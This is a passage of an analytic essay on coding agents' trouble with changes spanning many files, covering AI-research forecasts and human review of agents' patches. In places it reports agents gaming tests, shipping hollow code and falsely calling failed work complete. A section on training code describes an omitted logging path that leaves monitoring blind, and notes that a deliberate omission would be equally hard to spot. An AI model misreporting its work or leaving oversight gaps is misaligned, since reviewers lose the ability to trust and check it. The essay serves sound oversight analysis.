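| Rewrite a program in another language | Often | Only for inputs that someone tries |
| Add the mandatory currency | Mostly | Only for direct calls, in a compiled language |
| Add tax rules to an invoicing service | Seldom | No |

Everyday work probably resembles the last two rows more often than the first two. New features have no older version to compare with, and their requirements are rarely complete enough to turn into a full set of tests. Large parts of a job can still be checked automatically. If a compiler reported the direct calls, 400 call sites would be hardly more dangerous than 12, although the accounting program that assumes euros would still go wrong.

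## What does the weakness imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

AI companies hope to automate their own research, so that AI does most of the work of building better AI. Forecasts of when that could happen often start from how well models write code. If agents struggle with changes that span many files, and AI research needs many such changes, the predicted dates may be too early. The size of the error depends on how much of the work requires these changes and how quickly agents are getting better at them.

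### From coding tasks to a date

Many forecasters rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

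METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the tasks it completed 80% of the time took people only a little over an hour. That fits a β of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% one.

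*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports slower growth over the longer run, with a doubling time of 196 days.

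The simplest forecast extends the trend. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h to a target H is

D × log₂(H/h).

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, which is 22 months at the recent rate (September 2028) or 40 months at the older rate.

The forecaster then has to decide what horizon would be long enough for research, which is largely a guess. More elaborate models, such as the AI Futures Model, also let AI speed up its own development, so the doubling time shrinks as the horizon grows. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simpler version that estimates when AI could do nearly all AI research and development.

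The early 2026 blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. It predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designed the tasks it used before November to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a program can check. It notes that most real work instead draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing codebase. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

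Someone who has maintained the billing program for years might finish a job like the currency change in an hour, while a freelancer might need an afternoon to find all the places that send invoices. An agent that can do this job has a time horizon of an afternoon by METR's standard, but it saves the experienced programmer only an hour.

METR also doesn't count a job as long if people could easily split it into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, making one identical edit at 400 call sites is a short task, however many files it touches. So we can infer little from a model's time horizon about how well it handles changes spread across many files. Length alone is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks about as long as its time horizon, always failed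 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Spread across files may partly explain why some tasks of equal length are harder, but we can't tell from these figures.

The November update comes closer to real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that are far longer or more open-ended than the old ones, and some of the new tasks need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures don't lower the 27-hour figure, which comes from tasks with checkable answers. They also concern judgement, which is a different problem from keeping edits consistent across a large codebase.

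The choice of tasks strongly affects the measured time horizon. METR's earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. A set of changes to large codebases could plausibly give a much lower horizon.

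The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about four months.

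Fithian (2026) points out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already past 30 minutes.

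Suppose the horizon for changes in a large codebase is a tenth of the horizon METR measures. The table shows how many months it would take to reach a horizon of one working year.

| Horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 months | 40 months |
| 2.7 hours | 34 months | 61 months |

At the fast rate, being ten times worse at wide changes delays a model by a year. Slower growth causes a longer delay, even for a model that starts at 27 hours. Evidence about how fast agents are improving is therefore more important to a forecaster than evidence that they are bad at wide changes today. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. This gives some reason for caution, because companies may find it harder to train models on wide changes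 if the tests for those changes miss a lot.

### If part of the work stays slow

The argument that wide changes are a bottleneck doesn't depend on time horizons. Suppose agents do most research work s times as fast as people but can't help with changes spanning many files. If those changes took up a share f of the working time before agents arrived, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f)/s + f).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it for programs that can only partly benefit from extra processors.

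Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, 20 of them on wide changes, and agents do everything except the wide changes ten times as fast. The other 80 hours shrink to 8 and the 20 hours remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is only 3.6 times as fast. If wide changes took only 5 of the 100 hours, the project would take 14.5 hours and be 6.9 times as fast.

| Share of work not sped up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
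|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the 20% case, making the agents another ten times faster would barely help. The problem would also be obvious, since the wide changes would now fill 20 of the remaining 28 hours.

The weakest assumption is that agents don't help with wide changes at all, since an agent that fails more than half the time can still remove a good part of the bottleneck. In WideSWE, the best agent solved 42.5% of changes that spanned several repositories. If it could take over that share of the 20 hours, and people did the rest by hand, 11.5 hours would remain. The project would then take 19.5 hours, which is 5.1 times as fast. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the time people spend finding out which attempts failed.

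The 20% and 5% are also invented. A researcher who mostly writes short experiments may spend almost no time on wide changes, while an engineer who maintains the code for training large models may do little else.

### Research code may be easier to change

An experiment often needs only a short new program that nobody else's code relies on, so there are no old call sites to miss. Agents have become good at small, self-contained research problems, some of which are in METR's task set. On a task that involved training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded every time. On another, about predicting how a model's performance changes with its size, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% between the two models.

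Writing new code isn't always easy for agents, though. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building AI agents from scratch, editing the code of existing ones, and improving them toward a measurable target. No coding agent came close to meeting the requirements. Some fitted their work to the examples they could see, and some wrote code that looked complete but did little when it ran. When an experiment does work, somebody usually has to add the idea to the large codebase that trains and runs the company's main models, so the changes spanning many files may just come later in the project.

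Companies can also reorganise that codebase to suit agents by putting fixed boundaries between its parts, writing more tests, or moving to a language with a strict compiler. GitHub and Anthropic did the last of these when they used agents to rewrite important programs in Rust. If this halved the share of wide changes from 20% to 10%, the speed-up in the example would rise from 3.6 to 5.3. The reorganisation is itself an enormous change, but a company only has to do it once and benefits from it in every later change.

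The most persuasive reply is that people keep underestimating how fast such gaps close. On January 14, 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would find by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software already looked much too conservative.

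Cotra pointed out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November maximum of 27 hours is close to the January median, so the original forecast may have been better than its author thought in March. The comparison isn't exact, because the November tasks are new and harder. The episode is a good reason not to treat an agent's current limits as lasting, but it is weaker evidence that forecasts should always be shorter.

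### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Companies that develop AI can observe how it affects their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

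Agents' success varies a lot by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Changes spanning many files may well be part of the difficulty, because inference software has to serve many users quickly and much else probably depends on it. But a hard speed problem in a single file would produce the same result.

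Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these internal results contradict the popular forecasts. Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, and compares it with a projection based on METR's trend and a general index of AI capabilities. For the same models, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the projection is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, so that figure must be about 12 minutes.

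Much of that gap seems to come from the projection. METR's own November maximum was 27 hours at 50% success, not 80%. If success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours, roughly 13 times OpenAI's figure. The ratio seems similar at 50% success, since 27 hours is about ten times the length of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, which had a 46% success rate. These comparisons are rough because the models and tasks differ, but both suggest that agents inside OpenAI are around a year behind what METR's measurements would imply.

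Some of that year may also be an artefact. Naam responds to the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look very short.

Naam's more worrying claim for anyone expecting automation soon is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. A growing gap can delay automation by years, rather than by the fixed amount that a constant gap would. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, which is too short to establish a different growth rate.

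Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, yet its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

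A human who steers a change may do very little of the work, so 88% shouldn't go into the formula as the share of work that agents don't speed up. That would limit the total speed-up to 1.14 times. Imagine 100 changes that used to take an hour each. If 88 of them now need 12 minutes of someone's time and the rest need none, people spend 17.6 hours instead of 100, and the work goes 5.7 times as fast. If the 88 need 45 minutes each, people spend 66 hours, and the work goes only 1.5 times as fast.

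In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts could be true. Progress might have slowed without AI's help, so the index could have stayed steady despite a real contribution, or the help may have become important only recently. But the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's claim was a remark in an interview.

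The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October study of the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

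If changes spanning many files were a severe bottleneck, it is a little surprising that METR didn't see it. But outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

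A doubling is also compatible with a large bottleneck. If agents accounted for the whole doubling by doing their share of the work ten times as fast, the other 44% of the work would have gone no faster. If they did their share only three times as fast, the figure would be 25%. The work that went no faster would include everything agents don't speed up, such as waiting for a model to train or deciding which idea to try, so changes spanning many files would be only part of it.

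### Passing the tests without finishing the job

SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from a team led by Xinping Lei, suggests that real jobs contain difficulties that ordinary coding tests miss. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a simulated software company with 101 assignments, each in a different repository. For every assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold pieces of the requirements, some of which conflict. The agent has to find out what they want and then build it.

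The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but finished fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that the colleagues held. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as finished.

Independent mistakes alone don't seem to explain the gap between 63% and 8%. They could produce a gap of that size, since an agent that got each of six parts right 63% of the time would finish 6% of assignments. But when the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, the models' test scores rose by about 16 points. With six independent parts, that should have raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate to about 24%, but it didn't rise at all. Almost every assignment seems to have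 contained something that the agents couldn't do even with complete requirements, or that the tests graded too strictly.

This is evidence against assuming that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can take over a few days of a colleague's work. It is weaker evidence about changes spanning many files, because the benchmark mixes them with asking questions and settling conflicts. The company in the benchmark is also simulated, and in a real one a colleague might notice that the agent had forgotten to ask something.

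### What should change a forecast

The low completion rate on SWE-CoWork isn't by itself a good reason to expect automated research to arrive much later. Low scores on new benchmarks have often risen within months, as they did on DeepSWE. A completion rate that stayed low through several generations of models, while their scores on shorter tasks kept rising, would be stronger evidence of a delay.

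A shorter time horizon on real work should delay a forecast, but only by a limited amount. At the current growth rate, an agent that is ten times worse at changes spanning many files is a year behind. Slower growth on such changes would be much stronger evidence for a long delay. There are hints of slower growth in Naam's comparison, and another year of the same data from OpenAI would make the case for it far more convincing.

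DeepMind's steady progress is a good reason to lengthen any forecast that assumes research speeds up as soon as AI writes most of the code, whether the remaining obstacle is changes that span many files, computing power or the choice of ideas. Anthropic's faster progress should shorten the same forecast, though by less than if Anthropic had let METR publish the evidence.

Agents' successes with very large proofs are weak evidence that AI research will be automated soon, because research code has no checker as complete as Lean is for proofs. A mistake in training code may only show up as a model that learns slightly worse than it should.

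METR or one of the companies could directly measure how spreading a change across many files affects agents' performance. They would need tasks that take people equally long, some confined to one file and others spread over twenty, and would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models. Wide changes would add a fixed delay to the forecast if the time horizons for both kinds of task grew at the same rate, and a growing delay if the horizon for wide changes grew more slowly.

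## What does it imply for the people who must review agents' work?

Most teams have someone read a change before it goes into the main version of a program. On GitHub, the author opens a pull request, and a reviewer merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it. When the author is a coding agent, the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code. Incomplete changes are hard for that person to catch because the diff doesn't show the edits the agent missed.

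### Three missing calls

Suppose an agent makes currency a required argument of send_invoice, updates the nightly job and the documentation, and fixes 9 of the 12 call sites. Every edit is correct, and the reviewer finds nothing to object to in the diff. But the diff shows only the edits and a few unchanged lines around each, so it omits the other three calls, which are in files the agent never touched.

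Careful reading of the diff would expose a wrong argument, such as a country passed instead of a currency, but not the calls the agent missed. To find those, the reviewer has to search the whole repository for send_invoice and compare the results with the edits. The search takes a minute, but the reviewer may not think to do it, because nine matching edits give the impression that somebody already has. To catch the accounting program that assumes euros, the reviewer must know that it exists.

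The reviewer has to work out the dependencies again. If a programmer would need three hours to find the places that need changing and one hour to edit them, a reviewer who wants to be sure the agent found them all may have to repeat much of the three hours. In that case, the agent saves little more than the hour of editing.

Reviewers look beyond the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this part of the problem doesn't seem specific to agents.

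Older research on changes written by people supports the same conclusion. Farrag cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found in 2013 that reviewers at Microsoft had the most difficulty understanding the change, and Bosu and colleagues, who found in 2015 that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files.

### When does delegating save time?

Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, reviewing the agent's patch takes r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the patch is right, the programmer has spent only r. If it's wrong, the programmer has spent r and still has to do the task, so the expected time is

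r + (1 − p)·h.

This is less than h only if

r < p·h.

If an agent succeeds 40% of the time on a change that would take a programmer 8 hours, delegating saves time on average only when the review takes less than 3.2 hours. With a 2-hour review, delegating takes the programmer 6.8 hours on average and saves 1.2. With a 4-hour review, it takes 8.8 hours, which is longer than making the change without the agent.

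An agent with a 40% success rate is worth using only if review takes less than 40% of the time the job would take by hand. Changes that span many files make that harder to achieve, because the agent succeeds less often and the reviewer has to search for what is missing.

The formula underestimates the value of delegating because it treats a failed patch as worthless. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could go into the project as it was. With p at zero, the formula implies that delegating could never save time. But METR estimated that repairing a patch would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes for the whole job. Delegating would therefore have saved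 time if writing the request and reviewing the patch took less than 36 minutes.

These are rough estimates by people who didn't write the original code. The tasks came from a trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI than without it, so 36 minutes may have been easy to use up.

### What slips through

So far the reviewer has caught every failure. Now let m be the share of faulty patches that the reviewer misses, and d the hours that each missed fault costs later. The condition becomes

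r < p·h − (1 − p)·m·(d − h).

If the reviewer misses a fifth of the faulty patches and each one takes 20 hours to fix later, the limit falls from 3.2 hours to about 1.8. If a missed fault takes less than the original 8 hours, the formula oddly implies that missing it saves time. That can be true of the programmer's time, since adding a forgotten call site takes a minute whenever somebody finds it, but it leaves out the effect on customers whose refunds crashed in the meantime.

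The faults also add up. Suppose a team receives 10 wide patches a week:

| Patches per week | Agent succeeds | Reviewer misses | Faulty patches merged per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 40% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 30 | 40% | 50% | 9 |
| 30 | 80% | 50% | 3 |

In the third row, the team reviews three times as many patches in the same time, so each gets a third of the attention. The 50% is a guess at the effect. The team then merges 7.5 times as many faulty patches, although the agent is no worse than before. Even if the agent's success rate doubles, as in the last row, the team still merges more than twice as many faulty patches as it did at the start.

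A tripling is plausible. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

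### What maintainers turn down

The p in these formulas should be the chance that the patch is good enough to merge, which is lower than a benchmark score. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by human developers, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%.

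Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Suppose an agent scores 64% on the tests and maintainers accept 40% of its patches. On an 8-hour job, the test score would justify up to 5.1 hours of review, but the acceptance rate would justify only 3.2.

The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human author would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The developers' patches averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the study is much stronger evidence about the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments than about changes spanning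 many files.

In the smaller 2025 study, four of the 15 reviewed patches had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. Most projects keep tests and documentation in separate files from the code, so these agents had fixed the central file and left out much of what goes with it.

### When agents arrive in a company

The best field evidence comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, who followed 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. Programmers produced more code, but output rose less than the amount of code did. An industry-wide trend can't easily explain these results, because the study compared companies that had just adopted agents with others that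 hadn't yet. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with data on 720,542 engineers up to August 2026.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds a similar loss between commits and releases. Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, coding tools up to and including autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The paper attributes this gap to human bottlenecks. Some of it may be harmless, though, because a team can put more work into each release instead of releasing more often.

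Both results cover all kinds of changes. The evidence on size is weaker because it compares pull requests that also differ in other ways. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) finds that maintainers are less likely to merge larger changes by agents, even when the analysis adjusts for which agent wrote them and how much attention reviewers gave them. Destefanis and colleagues, whom Farrag cites, also found a negative relation between size and merging for every agent they studied. A large change may go unmerged because it's hard to review, because it contains more mistakes, or because nobody wanted it.

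Simple comparisons between agents and people can also mislead because their pull requests may differ in size. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones, after similar review times. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests change fewer files on average. If that also holds for Claude Code, its pull requests were accepted less often even though they should have been easier.

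When authors revised a pull request, they typically added half as many files again, so a four-file change would grow to six. The median was the same for agents and people. Some of those files probably should have been in the first version, and human authors evidently leave things out too.

Reviewers may also be getting less thorough. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tracked 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents may not be the cause. Chen and Stratton found that reviews got slower, but both findings could be true, since a company can require a review that a volunteer on a public project might skip.

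*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that public projects have become much less likely to merge agents' pull requests without review. The share merged this way fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests.

However, reviewers may approve a change without checking its result. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make programs faster. Maintainers accepted between 31% and 37% where the agent had little or no record in the project, and 70% where it had a good one. The content of the fix made little detectable difference to acceptance. They then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. Speed-ups are unusually hard to judge by reading, so merged bug fixes are probably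 more reliable. Still, a reviewer who trusts the author instead of searching the code can easily miss a forgotten call site.

### Code that trains and monitors AI

AI companies have the same problem with the code that trains and monitors their models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer who still wants to read every line has roughly eight times as much to read. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep pace.

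An omission in this kind of code can be worse than a crash. Suppose a company logs every command that its models run during training, so that people can check for misbehaviour. An agent adds a new way to run commands, used in six places, and connects the logging in only five. Training works and the tests pass, but people reading the log can't tell whether the models misbehaved in the sixth place. The missing log entries may never cause a failure that anyone notices, whereas a missing currency eventually crashes a refund. The omissions in WideSWE and ProMax look like ordinary mistakes, but a reviewer who can't spot them couldn't spot a deliberate omission either.

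One hopeful view is that while agents fail at wide changes, companies have to keep people who understand the whole codebase, and those people will know what the agents are doing to it. Google DeepMind found that 88% of its code changes still needed a human, which fits this view. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews, which suggests that people are doing real checking, though it slows the work somewhat.

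But failures keep people involved only if people notice them. A patch with nine correct edits and three missing ones can go into the product if it still compiles. Some people worry that agents will produce plausible but incomplete work faster than anyone can check it, and the volume of agents' work at Meta and Anthropic makes this a practical concern.

Review also doesn't seem to be holding Anthropic back much, since METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration there. But as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so unnoticed faults could still be building up in the surrounding code. On balance, agents' weakness on changes spanning many files looks like a poor safeguard, because although it slows them down, the failures that matter most for oversight are the least likely to prompt a person to step in.

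### Smaller patches and a stated scope

Smaller patches are easier to read, but a mandatory argument can't simply go in one call site at a time, because the program would be broken in between. The team can do it in stages:

1. Add the currency as an optional argument, so that old calls still work.
2. Update the call sites in batches of three or four.
3. Make the argument mandatory and remove the default.

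Dividing the work helps reviewers find wrong edits more than missing ones. Each patch is short, and the program works after each one, but a forgotten call doesn't appear in a small patch any more than in a large one. The last stage exposes it in a compiled language, but in Python somebody has to search for leftover calls before that stage, or the refund screen will crash as before.

Requiring agents to state the scope of a change would help reviewers catch omissions. Along with the patch, the agent would submit the search it ran, every place it found, and a reason for each place it left unchanged. If it reported finding twelve calls and changing nine, the reviewer would know to check the other three. If it reported finding only nine, the reviewer could run the same search and compare the count.

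The list in a scope statement is only as good as the search behind it, but it is useful because another program can check it. The reviewer shouldn't confuse it with a long description. Awan found that pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% after agents arrived, but the added length doesn't make them more accurate. On Multi-step SWE, agents called the work complete in half of their final reports on failed steps.

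*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) offers some support for this from 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers complained that authors who used AI took too little responsibility for the result. One of the strategies they found most useful was moving some of the reviewer's burden to earlier stages of the work. Asking the author to account for every call site would do that.

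### Stronger tests

Tests can reject some failures before anyone reads them. If only a share s of the patches passes the tests and reaches the reviewer, delegating saves time when

r < p·h / s.

Suppose the tests accept every good patch and reject half of the bad ones. Out of 100 patches, 40 good and 30 bad ones remain, so s is 0.7 and the limit on review time rises from 3.2 hours to 4.6. If a reviewer misses a fifth of the bad patches, the number that get through falls from 12 to 6, or to slightly more than 6 if the remaining faults are harder to see.

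Somebody other than the agent needs to write the tests, because the agent may have misread the request, and the tests need to cover places the agent might forget. For example, a short test could parse the whole program and fail if any call to send_invoice lacks a currency, which would give Python much of the protection Java already has. Passing tests still don't guarantee that the job is finished, as the gap between tests and checklists on SWE Atlas showed.

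### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change, however many there are. At Anthropic, one reads each proposed change before it merges. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had passed the checks in place at the time. At that rate, the number of faulty patches that slip through would fall from 12 in every 100 to 8. That is a worthwhile improvement from a check that costs little, but the estimate covers only known bugs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

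Other evidence is less encouraging. The models that judged finished work on BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time. Murphy-Hill found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Teams with the longest queues may have been the first to try it, which would hide a benefit, but the result still suggests that AI review alone does not solve the problem.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. The survey portrays human reviewers as overloaded, which suits its sponsor, CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review.

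An agent that misread the request as being only about Go will probably approve a patch that changes only Go, but a different model might not make the same mistake. On TensorBench, the two strongest agents' failures overlapped barely more than chance would predict. That is a reason to try another company's model as the reviewer, although failing at different tasks doesn't prove that either agent could spot the other's mistakes.

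The AI reviewer's task may matter more. Most review tools look for faults in the diff, which doesn't contain the missing edits. A reviewer could instead read the request before seeing the patch, list every place that should change, and then report which of those places the patch leaves untouched. Strong agents already find most ordinary dependencies by searching, so they should be able to find the three forgotten calls. A person could then check those in a few minutes and spend the rest of the review on links like the one to the accounting program, which neither agent is likely to find.
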